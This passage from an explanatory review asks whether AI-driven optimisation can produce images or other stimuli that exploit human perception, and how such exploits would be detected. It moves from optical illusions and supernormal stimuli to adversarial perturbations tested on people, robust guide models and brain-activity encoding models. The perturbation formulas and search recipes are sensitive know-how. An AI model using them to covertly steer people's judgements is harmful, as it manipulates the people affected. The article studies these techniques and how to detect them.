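# Whether AI-Generated Content Can Exploit Human Perception and Preference, and How This Would Be Detected

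## Illusions, exaggerated signals and the search for effective stimuli

A visual illusion is a systematic error in perception that usually persists even when the viewer knows the facts. Psychologists have studied illusions since the nineteenth century, mainly to learn how ordinary sight works, but designers can also use them because the errors are predictable. Traffic engineers, for example, paint converging marks on roads so that drivers overestimate their speed and slow down. In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) classify this as a helpful use of illusion, and misleading scale and contrast in advertisements as a harmful one.

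For most of that history people found such inputs by hand. Artificial intelligence (AI) can automate the search. One model produces images, video or text in any quantity, another predicts how people will respond, and a program keeps whatever scores best. It is still an open question whether this kind of search can find inputs that do to emotion, choice and taste what a good illusion does to sight, and how anyone would detect it. Older research on illusions and on exaggerated signals in animals shows fairly clearly what a weakness in a perceiver looks like.

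### The Müller-Lyer illusion

A horizontal line with fins that spread outward beyond its ends, like an arrow's feathers, looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back over it, like an arrowhead. The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described this illusion in 1889. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) cites measurements in which the shorter-looking line had to be about 28% longer than the other before people judged the two equal. Blindfolded people who traced raised versions of the figure with a finger made nearly the same error, about 30%.

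The image on the retina is flat, and many different arrangements of objects could have produced it, so vision relies on shortcuts that are right most of the time. Howe and Purves looked in outdoor scenes for a shortcut that would explain why the Müller-Lyer error always runs in one direction. They scanned fields, trees and slopes with a laser that recorded the distance to every point, laid templates of the Müller-Lyer figure over the images, and calculated the physical length of the object behind each match. Patterns with spreading fins came, on average, from longer objects. A visual system that treats spreading fins as evidence of greater length will therefore do well outdoors, but it will also see the line with spreading fins as longer when two drawn lines are equal.

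The account is appealing, but Amir and Firestone do not commit themselves to it, and no account has won general agreement. In other theories, the illusion comes from averaging over the whole figure, the loss of fine detail early in vision, or eye movements that overshoot the ends of the line. Several mechanisms may act together. Psychologists also dispute how far upbringing alters the strength of the effect. Guppies show the effect too. Fish that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line with the spreading fins. A designer can still use the illusion knowing only the direction of the error and its rough size, and an automatic search would not need a theory either.

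Measuring the lines does not make them look equal. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision runs largely without access to what a person believes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Amir and Firestone also quote, added that a viewer can learn to distrust any line with fins on it, and so believe and act correctly, while still seeing one line as longer.

Long visual training may protect against illusions better than a sentence of explanation does. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) asked 44 radiologists and radiographers and 107 students to pick the longer line or larger shape on first impression. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the two groups did not differ when the true difference in length was 20% or less, but at differences of 28% and 36% the experts were right 96% of the time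 and the students 87%. The gap was wider for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change the apparent size of a central one, though even the experts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the students. There was no gap for an illusion involving drawings of tabletops. Years of experience did not predict accuracy among the experts, so it is unclear how the advantage develops.

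### Signals stronger than the natural ones

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one it exaggerates. The term comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett recounts early findings that birds that lay small, pale, speckled eggs preferred to sit on giant bright blue dummies with black dots, and that male stickleback fish ignored a real rival to attack a dummy with a redder underside.

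Tinbergen's most famous subjects were herring gull chicks, which get a parent to regurgitate food by pecking at the red patch on its yellow beak. When Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours, they pecked more at black than at red in the original data, although textbooks report that they preferred red. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) explain in *Tinbergen revisited* that Tinbergen later blamed the method, because he had shown the red-patched head far more often than any other, and adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, reproduces the abstract of a companion essay in which ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's published accounts increasingly departed from the data over the years, including on when and how the experiment took place.

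Ten Cate's group then ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When red appeared more often than the rest, it again failed to come first. When every model appeared equally often, red came first and the others kept their order. Tinbergen's hunch was right, although he had never done the experiment that would have supported it. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most, and repetition alone had pushed the most attractive signal down the ranking.

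A preference for red is still a preference for the natural signal, but Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) reported a supernormal result in gulls. Chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks very little like a gull. They did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so with a related species, comparing the rod with an ordinary cardboard head in three experiments. In the first, the rod drew 21.7 pecks in thirty seconds and the head 17.1, a difference of 27%. In the second, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the head, 20.9 against 10.4. In the third, the figures were 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that chance could explain. The rod's count stayed about the same throughout, while the head's nearly doubled between the second and third experiments. Ross-Smith suggests that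 the chicks pecked more at everything in the third experiment, where most of the other models had several of the rod's features. A report of how strong an exaggerated signal is therefore needs to describe the other stimuli presented with it.

Ross-Smith also varied the rod's dimensions and found that exaggeration helped only up to a point. Among seven diameters from 1 to 12 millimetres, pecking rose from 13.3 at the thinnest to 18.6 at 3 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at the thickest. Stripes of 2 to 3 millimetres worked best, and when Ross-Smith added the rod's features to an ordinary head one at a time, the white stripes had the largest effect. It is still unclear why the chicks like the rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill seen from below, but a cardboard bill drawn from below did no better than the usual side view. The rod may look like a worm, or the preference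 may be an accident of the chick's nervous system.

Barrett extends the idea to people, who make exaggerated signals for themselves, such as sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes, television, and diatribes about menacing enemies. In Barrett's view, human instincts evolved when sugar and strangers were rare, and the modern world supplies both in concentrated form, with results that include obesity and unusually violent wars.

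The animal evidence supports only part of this. The chicks that chose between rod and head had hatched in an incubator and had no experience of parents (those that Ross-Smith used to tune the rod's width and stripes came from nests and probably had some), and pecking is a single response that an observer can count. A person's response to a soft drink also depends on habit, price, company and the body's control of appetite, and overeating may have more to do with appetite control than with any preference for exaggerated sweetness. Researchers could at least compare natural and concentrated versions of a drink side by side, which they couldn't do for a war. Peak shift is a better reason to extend the animal findings to people than a shared evolutionary past. Animals that have learned to respond to one stimulus and ignore another often respond most strongly to a new one that lies beyond the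 rewarded example, further from the unrewarded one. Learned tastes as well as inborn ones can therefore peak outside the range of ordinary experience. The animal work makes it plausible that such peaks exist in people and that a search could reach them, but it gives no estimate of their size. Barrett thinks people can recognise these triggers and override them, which fits Kahneman's description of the finned lines, where the person still feels the pull but acts differently.

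### The general recipe

Ross-Smith's work with the rod was a small search, and it has most of the parts of a large one. There has to be a generator, which produces candidates (knitting needles and paint, in this case). There has to be a way of scoring them, a procedure for choosing what to try next, and a constraint that rules some candidates out. Ross-Smith scored rods by showing them to chicks. An AI system can use a guide model instead, a neural network whose predictions of the human response direct the search, and can score millions of candidates before any person sees one. In symbols, the task is to

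$$\text{maximise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the input, for instance an image represented as a list of pixel values. The function $f$ is the guide model, and $f(x)$ is the response it predicts, such as the chance of a click or a rating of trustworthiness. The original image is $x_0$, $d$ measures how far the new image differs from it, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the designer allows. With a very small $\varepsilon$, the recipe produces adversarial perturbations, which are slight computed changes that alter how a system or a person classifies an image. The designer may instead require only that $x$ look like a photograph, or that a message stay under two hundred words.

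The simplest search tries many candidates and keeps the best. When $f$ is a neural network, a program can do much better, because calculus gives the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises $f(x)$ fastest. The program changes $x$ slightly in that direction, checks the limit, and repeats.

The search returns the input that the guide model rates highest, which may not be the input that affects people most. The guide model's output is a measurable proxy for what a designer or user wants. If $h(x)$ is the response that real people would give and $e(x)$ is the model's error, then the model's output is $f(x) = h(x) + e(x)$. The search increases this sum, whether the increase comes from the human response or from the error.

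A toy calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose a thousand images all have the same true effect, 5 points on some scale, and the model's predictions miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest prediction among the thousand will be about 11.5. People who see that image will still respond with 5. With a million images the winning prediction climbs to nearly 15 and the true effect has not moved. If the true effects also vary, with the same spread as the errors and independently of them, then about half of the apparent gain is real. (This assumes bell-shaped distributions. A search that follows the gradient can do worse, since it may leave the range of inputs on which the model was trained, where the errors need not be random at all.)

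The evidence is mixed on how much a guide model's errors overlap with human errors. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that HMAX, a computer model of part of the visual system, reproduces the illusion and, like people, shows a stronger effect when the fins are sharper. A search run against HMAX could therefore rediscover a genuine human weakness. But Yang and colleagues describe vision models that react to pixel-level changes in ways people do not, and report that networks trained to match people's judgements of illusions sometimes showed a stronger illusion than the people did. Because a high $f(x)$ alone doesn't show which sort of error the search has found, the result has to be tested on people.

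Even a perfect prediction of clicks would leave a second gap, between clicks and the interest they are used to measure, because people also click on things they wish they had not seen.

### Exploit, persuasion and manipulation

An exploit is an input, found by design or search, that reliably produces a response the person's own standards would not support. Persuasion changes a person's mind by offering reasons or evidence that they can assess. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or misusing their judgement, often covertly. Three examples do not fit these definitions neatly.

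On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included several seconds of red and blue flashes, at about twelve a second. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children, many with seizures. Photosensitive epilepsy, the tendency to have seizures in response to flashing light or certain patterns, affects roughly one person in 4,000. No one would endorse having a seizure by their own standards, and understanding the cause doesn't protect a susceptible person who keeps looking. But the animators only wanted to show an explosion, so on a strict reading the broadcast was an accident, and the flash pattern became an exploit only for someone who later used it knowing its effect. The word "reliably" also needs qualification here, because the flashes left the great majority of viewers unharmed. "Injury" is a better word than "manipulation", since the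 flashes bypassed viewers' judgement completely and were not aimed at it. The mechanism is narrow enough to be caught by a physical rule, and British and Japanese broadcasting guidelines restrict flashing above about three flashes a second.

A search can also produce a good argument. A campaigner might test a thousand drafts and send out the one that changes the most minds. If its premises are true and its readers can check them, this is persuasion, however hard the campaigner searched, because the readers' own standards support the change. Learning about the other 999 drafts should not change their minds back. But if the draft works by leaving out a fact that would have reversed the conclusion, it misuses the readers' judgement, even if every sentence in it is true.

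A dessert may well be a supernormal stimulus if its sugar, fat and texture were tuned over many trials until diners finished the plate. It does not exploit a diner who knows this, orders it and is glad afterwards, but the definition of an exploit fits if the diner has resolved to cut down on sugar, finishes the dessert every evening and regrets it every night. Whether the dessert is an exploit therefore depends on the particular person's standards, and chemical analysis alone cannot settle it. A definition that ignored those standards would count all good cooking as an exploit, but including them makes a quick test difficult, because standards can be vague, can differ between evening and morning, and may themselves be the product of earlier influence.

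### Four questions for any claimed exploit

Any statement of the effect's size needs a unit and a comparison, as with the 28% for the Müller-Lyer lines. The natural comparison is the best ordinary input, such as a good photograph or text by a competent human writer, because outperforming a blank screen proves little. Ross-Smith got both a doubling and near-zero results with the same kind of rod.

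Stimuli differ in how precisely someone can aim their effects. With the Müller-Lyer figure, a designer can choose which line will look longer and adjust the difference by changing the angle of the fins. The *Pokémon* flashes affected whichever viewers happened to be susceptible. Precision also means producing only the intended response, so an image meant to produce trust is poorly aimed if it also produces unease.

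One test is whether the effect persists once the person knows about it. Perception, belief and action need to be measured separately, because someone who has measured the lines in an illusion still sees them as unequal, but believes they are equal and cuts wood to the correct length. A general warning that manipulation exists is also much weaker than telling the person which feature of the image causes the effect. Persistence alone doesn't show that an effect is an exploit, because a sound argument also remains persuasive after disclosure. The two differ in whether the person, once informed, still endorses their response.

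The Müller-Lyer effect lasts as long as the viewer looks at the figure. Repetition can weaken a response, as it did in ten Cate and colleagues' chicks, so a test of a single exposure may overstate the effect of a thousand. It could also understate the effect on beliefs and tastes if small changes add up, and a study that ends when the participant leaves the room will miss that accumulation.

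## Small image changes that alter what people see

Object recognition is a convenient task for testing the search for effective inputs on people. The experimenter knows what the original photograph showed and what the altered version is meant to look like, so answers are easy to score. The idea came from machine vision, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too slight for them to notice could make a neural network assign the wrong label with high confidence to a photograph it had previously labelled correctly, such as "truck" for a bear. People seemed immune to these changes, and many researchers concluded that networks and brains see in fundamentally different ways. Experiments since 2018 have weakened the simple form of that conclusion.

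### Computing a perturbation

A colour photograph has three numbers for every pixel, each usually between 0 and 255, and a classifier network uses them to compute a probability for each of its categories. The aim is to raise the probability of a chosen category, such as "dog". The gradient gives the slope of that probability with respect to each number in the image.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a standard procedure that relies only on the sign of each slope. The program moves every number by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that favours "dog". If a number has now strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the program pulls it back to the limit. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats:

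$$x_i = \text{clip}_{[x_0-\varepsilon,\;x_0+\varepsilon]}\big(x_{i-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \log p(\text{dog}\mid x_{i-1}))\big)$$

This is a targeted perturbation, whereas an untargeted one lowers the probability of the correct category regardless of which category replaces it. Veerabadran and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks, since a perturbation that works on six networks at once is more likely to work on a seventh. They also rotated, scaled and shifted the image at random while searching for the perturbation, so that the result would not depend on one screen or viewing angle.

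The clipping step enforces an L-infinity budget, which caps the largest change to any single number. The other common limit is an L2 budget, which caps the straight-line distance between the two images. With $\delta$ for the list of changes, the two limits are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le \varepsilon$$

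An L-infinity limit caps how much each pixel value can change, though all of them may change at once. An L2 limit caps the total size of the perturbation, so the program can change one part of the picture a lot and leave the rest alone. If the perturbation exceeds the L2 limit, the program scales all of it down by the same factor.

The limits on image changes are hard to compare across studies because they use different measures. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used images made up of 150,528 values, each scaled from 0 to 1, and in its main tests allowed changes with an L2 distance of up to 30. On that scale, the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one is about 388, and between two typical photographs about 130. A change of 30, spread evenly, shifts every value by about 20 levels out of 255. Concentrated in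 one place, it would turn a black square of about 17 by 17 pixels white. The largest limit in Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments, an L-infinity distance of 16 levels, allows an L2 distance of up to about 24 in an image of this size, so the two studies' limits are closer than they look.

### Glimpses and near-identical pairs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran the first careful test on people, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed each with a burst of high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat or dog. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 levels, which is enough to notice. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the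 objects. The flipped version changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished the data as their first experiment, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which neither answer was right. For example, a participant might have to choose between cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog". People picked the targeted animal more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise. But with unlimited time, viewers generally still saw the original object. In a later untimed version with 50 people, error rates were 13.5% with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, but Veerabadran and colleagues accept that changes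 this large may simply have hidden useful detail.

The newer experiments removed the time limit and shrank the changes to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, who viewed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so participants could not choose by identifying it.

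In the first of these experiments, the photograph showed a cat, and one copy had been pushed towards "cat" and the other away from it. People chose the copy pushed towards "cat" 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. But a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening it, so the next experiment used photographs of other things and compared a push towards "cat" with a mirror image of the same perturbation. People chose the copy pushed towards "cat" 5 to 7 points more often than chance. Those copies looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, but a separate check indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

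The third design is the most convincing. The program pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked either which copy looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted towards the copy that matched the question, again by 5 to 7 points, which a general preference for the sharper or stranger picture cannot explain. The task is odd, though, because it is hard to know what someone means by saying that one omelette looks more like a cat than another.

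These effects are small, and they bias people's guesses while barely changing what they see. At a budget of 2 levels, people in this last design chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), written by two of the researchers, reports that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. Even at 16 levels, people made few mistakes when naming what a single altered picture showed.

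Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Participants compared perturbations from self-attention networks, which process an image as patches that can all influence one another, with perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up from local filters. They preferred the self-attention perturbations, which followed the edges in the picture more closely, so shape seems to matter.

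Both papers raise the worry that someone might make a politician's photograph look slightly more or less trustworthy, though neither tested trustworthiness. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population. That is true of their task, but outside it people rarely choose between two copies of one picture with nothing else to go on. A bias of two choices in a hundred could easily disappear once price, party or a headline also influences the decision.

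### Robust guide models

Much larger effects appeared when researchers changed the guide model. A robust model is a network that has had adversarial training. At each training step, a program computes a fresh perturbation that increases the network's error, and then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

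Here $f_\theta$ is the network with adjustable settings $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the network is wrong. Engineers developed adversarial training to make networks more secure. Ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that happen to go with a category in the training photographs but mean nothing to people. Small perturbations destroy those patterns, so adversarial training also discourages the network from using them. Changing the answer of a network trained this way, called a robust model, then takes a more substantial change to the image, often one that people recognise too. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a similar result for models of brain responses, where perturbations from robust models worked better on other models and fitted the known preferences of visual regions.

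Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and offered nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. With a robust guide model and an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers did not match the original category. Someone pressing buttons at random would miss the original category 89% of the time, so this result means that the original object had stopped guiding people's answers. It doesn't show whether they saw a different animal or nothing recognizable.

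In the targeted test, when the program pushed pictures towards a chosen category, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from random pressing. This comparison probably understates the effect, because someone looking at an unaltered picture of a bird would press "dog" far less than 11% of the time. The buttons also included the correct category for the original photograph, but people usually chose another.

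Within the same budget, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in real photographs of the target category. Blending needed a budget of about 47 before people chose the target more than 10% of the time, while the best robust guide needed 9. So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. The results of Veerabadran and colleagues fit this, since their largest perturbations came from ordinary networks and were nearly as large in L2 terms, but mostly didn't change how people named objects.

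The program's success rate at steering people towards a chosen category was 55% when it started from arbitrary internet images and 70% when it started from pure noise, although the pictures built from noise were often unconvincing. It could also push a picture towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and had some success in splitting people's answers between them. But people needed about twice as much perturbation as a robust network of the same type to be disrupted equally.

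The effects changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, unlike those that Elsayed and colleagues found only when images were shown briefly and then masked. But 800 milliseconds is still brief, and participants got no feedback on altered pictures, so the results don't show what happens with longer viewing or once a person knows about the change. Researchers could test the latter by showing people the original photograph next to the altered one, pointing out the differences, and asking again, which would be equivalent to measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

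### An illusion or a picture of a dog

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to differ in length, and a person can confirm the error with a ruler. It is less clear whether people are wrong when a program has edited a photograph of a bird until most of them answer "dog". The original photograph showed a bird, but the edited picture is no longer a record of what was in front of the camera, and if it now contains a muzzle and fur, "dog" is a fair description of it.

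Elsayed and colleagues dealt with the problem by treating an unhurried viewer's judgement as the truth. This works if that viewer still sees a cat in an altered picture of a cat, but they acknowledged that anyone who wanted to fool unhurried viewers would need a better standard than people's own labels.

A budget that limits how much an attack can change an image's pixels doesn't guarantee that people will still see the same thing. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways for a classifier to fail. It is too sensitive if its answer changes while the correct answer stays the same, and too invariant if the correct answer changes while its own does not. Work on adversarial perturbations usually assumes that no change within the budget can alter the correct answer. If that assumption is false, a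 network that ignores every such change will sometimes be wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used three people and the AI model GPT-4 as judges, classed 727 of 2,629 attacked pictures (28%) as invalid because the attack had drawn in a recognisable object of another category or made the labelled object impossible to see.

Many of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures probably belong with those, because the network and the people changed their answers together, as they would if someone had painted a dog over the bird. The edits, which nobody had found by hand, were surprisingly small. They left the picture much closer to the original than two ordinary photographs are to each other, but were enough to move most people to a category the program chose in advance.

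A longer look would help to sort the cases. If viewers still see a dog after inspecting the picture for a minute beside the original, it depicts a dog, however small the changes. If they then see only smudges on a bird's wing, their first impression was a mistake, though unlike a classic illusion it goes away once they know about the changes. Whether the picture is an exploit depends on the question the viewer is trying to answer. "Dog" may be a good description of what the picture shows even if the camera was pointed at a bird, and someone who passes the picture off as an untouched photograph is relying on people to assume that what it shows was in front of the camera.

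With the near-identical pairs, by contrast, the image changes only weakly influenced people's forced choices. Nobody saw a cat, so there was no false perception to explain.

### Response options and controversial stimuli

Forced-choice tests can also overstate how similar human perception is to a machine's. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested people on "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. When people had to choose between the network's label and a random one, they chose the network's 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

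Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* With 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches in 48 pictures to beat chance, and average agreement with the network was about 10%, against 2% by chance. They then tested whether agreement depended on the alternative labels. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network called a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess among random alternatives, so they offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can also contain a glowing curve. Over ten such images, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with the closer ones, where chance was 25%. People had been ruling out labels that did not fit the colour or shape, rather than seeing the objects the network named.

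This objection is strongest against fooling images, which start with no object in them. Participants in Gaziv and colleagues' study could choose the animal in the original photograph and mostly didn't, which is hard to explain by elimination. But they couldn't choose wolf, fox, bear or "none of these". The 60% might well have been lower if the options had included close alternatives.

A newer objection concerns the guide models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte's *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed searching for images that two models classify differently. If one model confidently classifies an image as a lion and the other confidently classifies it as a race car, any human answer counts against at least one of them, and nobody has to decide beforehand what the image really shows. In the paper's tests on small, simple images, people's answers tended to match those of robust models more than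 those of ordinary ones. When both models were robust, however, the search often produced images that people could not recognise.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching among the outputs of an image generator, so that every result contained something like an object. An evolutionary search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, keeping the settings that made two robust classifiers disagree most. Running the search on all six pairings of four classifiers produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels, with ten judgements for each image.

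The four models matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not guessing. Even on images that all ten participants classified the same way, the models matched their choices close to 50% of the time.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two models in a pair always disagree, so whenever one matches a person's choice the other misses, and the average over all four models has to be 50%. A single model could still have scored well above 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one of the models, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No model came near that with real people, although a measure that took account of confidence found a weak match for the two convolutional models.

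This built-in ceiling doesn't apply to models outside each pairing. On images designed to make other models disagree, the same four models agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time. Another seventeen robust models averaged 67.3%, while two people looking at the same image agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

Robust models can steer people well but predict their responses badly because the two studies searched for different kinds of pictures. Gaziv and colleagues' program looked for pictures that one model classified as a dog, and the features the model relied on often overlapped with those people use. Reznik and colleagues' program kept only pictures on which at least one of two models had to be wrong about how people would respond. Both models could still be useful for predicting responses to other pictures.

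Adversarial training also holds the network's answer steady only in a small region around each training photograph. The network's category boundaries can fall almost anywhere outside those regions, which is where the generator's images lay. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes similarly mixed results elsewhere, where people find artificial images derived from robust models easier to recognise, but the models' mistakes still differ from human ones.

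The models also differed. Reznik and colleagues' four main models were all trained against L-infinity perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues had already found that image changes made with such models altered what people saw much less than changes made with models trained with an L2 budget. A controversial-stimulus test of the L2 models would be a fairer check on the 60% result.

Partial overlap between how networks and people respond to images may be enough for someone trying to influence people, because they can try many images on a test audience and discard the ones that fail. It is much less useful to a platform that wants to screen uploads with a robust network instead of human viewers, because the network would have to be right about nearly every upload.

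### Images tuned to individuals

These searches all targeted people in general. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to target particular people, using handwritten digits so ambiguous that one person might read a 3 where another reads a 5. They collected 116,715 judgements from 246 participants and trained networks to predict them. Training on the whole group's answers improved predictions for these digits by about 20 points, and further training on one person's answers added about 5 more for that person.

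They then brought 18 new people into the laboratory. After about 500 trials, each participant had a personal model, and the program generated digits meant to make two particular people disagree, with one reading a 3, for example, and the other a 7. The share of images on which the pair split between the two intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than for the earlier, untuned set. Among those splits, however, the share in which each person read the digit intended for them rose by about 12 percentage points.

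A few hundred answers give some usable information about how one person sees. The gain is small, and it comes from images with no correct interpretation, where a slight personal tendency can decide the answer. It doesn't show that a program could make a chosen person see a dog in a clear photograph of a bird.

### Perturbations that teach

The same calculation can also help people recognise what a picture shows. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust model to strengthen the features of the correct category. This raised people's accuracy on animal photographs flashed for 17 milliseconds from 75% to 84%. Standard contrast and lighting adjustments changed the pixels more but did not improve accuracy.

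They then used a method called L-WISE to teach beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. Training started with easy, strongly enhanced pictures and gradually moved to harder, unaltered ones. The final test used only unaltered pictures. Accuracy was 60% for moths, compared with 47% in a control group, and 47% for skin lesions, compared with 38%. Guessing would give 25% in both tasks. Across the three tasks, the margin above chance grew by between 33% and 72%, and training took 20% to 23% less time.

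Choosing easier pictures accounted for some of this improvement. But enhancement alone, gradually reduced during training, raised the margin by 47% for moths and 57% for lesions. The perturbations therefore had an effect that outlasted the altered pictures. The test took place in the same session, so it isn't known whether the benefit lasted until the next day.

Learners who want to recognise melanoma would presumably welcome this kind of influence if someone explained it to them, so it is probably not an exploit. It could still teach them something false. Strong enhancement made pictures of harmless moles all look more like the same smooth blob, removing much of their real variety. The skin images also came mostly from pale-skinned patients, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the model may make every melanoma look more like one on light skin. A student trained this way could do well on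 a test drawn from the same collection but miss melanoma in patients with darker skin.

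## Images and video designed to activate chosen brain regions

The programs in the previous section searched for pictures that people would put in a chosen category. A program can also search for pictures that produce a chosen pattern of brain activity. When the aim is to produce a feeling or a desire, there is no correct answer to score, so the program might use activity in the relevant brain region instead. Researchers have good evidence that such a search can raise activity in the targeted region, but much less evidence that raising it changes what people feel or do.

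### Running an encoding model in reverse

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the image, video or text a person is given. To build one, researchers show someone thousands of photographs or hours of film and record the brain's response. In people, they mostly record it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that trail nerve-cell activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many cells.

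Scans are too scarce to train a large vision network from nothing, so researchers start with a network that already recognises objects. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, passed film clips through such a network and kept about 78,000 numbers describing its internal activity for each frame. If $\phi(x)$ is that list of numbers for image $x$, the predicted response of voxel $v$ is a weighted sum:

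$$\hat{y}_v(x) = w_v^\top \phi(x)$$

A method called ridge regression chooses the weights $w_v$ from the recorded responses $y_{v,i}$:

$$\min_{w_v}\; \sum_i \big(y_{v,i} - w_v^\top \phi(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \|w_v\|^2$$

The sum penalises wrong predictions. The last term penalises large weights, to keep the model from using its 78,000 weights to memorise noise, and the researchers set the strength of this penalty with $\lambda$. They then check the model's predictions on film they did not use to fit it.

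The route from pixels to predicted response is now one long calculation, so a program can follow its gradient. Shinkle and Lescroart started from random noise, averaged the predicted response over the voxels of a region $R$, and changed the image over 2,500 steps to raise that average:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R} \hat{y}_v(x)$$

This follows the general recipe, with predicted brain activity as the score. Other groups search the settings of an image generator instead of the pixels, which keeps the results closer to photographs. Neither method requires telling the program what the region does. Shinkle and Lescroart's images for face-selective voxels had eyes and mouths. Their images for voxels early in the visual system had high-contrast patches in the part of the view that those voxels respond to.

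The approach goes back to Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They fitted a model to cells in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, and synthesised images that drove chosen recording sites to unusually high activity. They could raise activity at the sites as a group and, to some extent, individually.

### Steering cells in macaques

Guy Gaziv and James DiCarlo, two of the researchers behind the animal-category experiments, later tried to do this more precisely and with ordinary photographs. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the pathway for recognising objects. They wanted to shift the activity at about ten recording sites into a chosen pattern,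 while otherwise keeping activity the same as the unaltered photograph would produce.

The researchers ran six two-day experiments in three macaques. On the first day, a monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs, twice each, while implanted electrodes recorded the responses. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust network to those recordings and used it to compute small changes to a new set of photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey the originals and the altered versions in random order, typically 40 times each.

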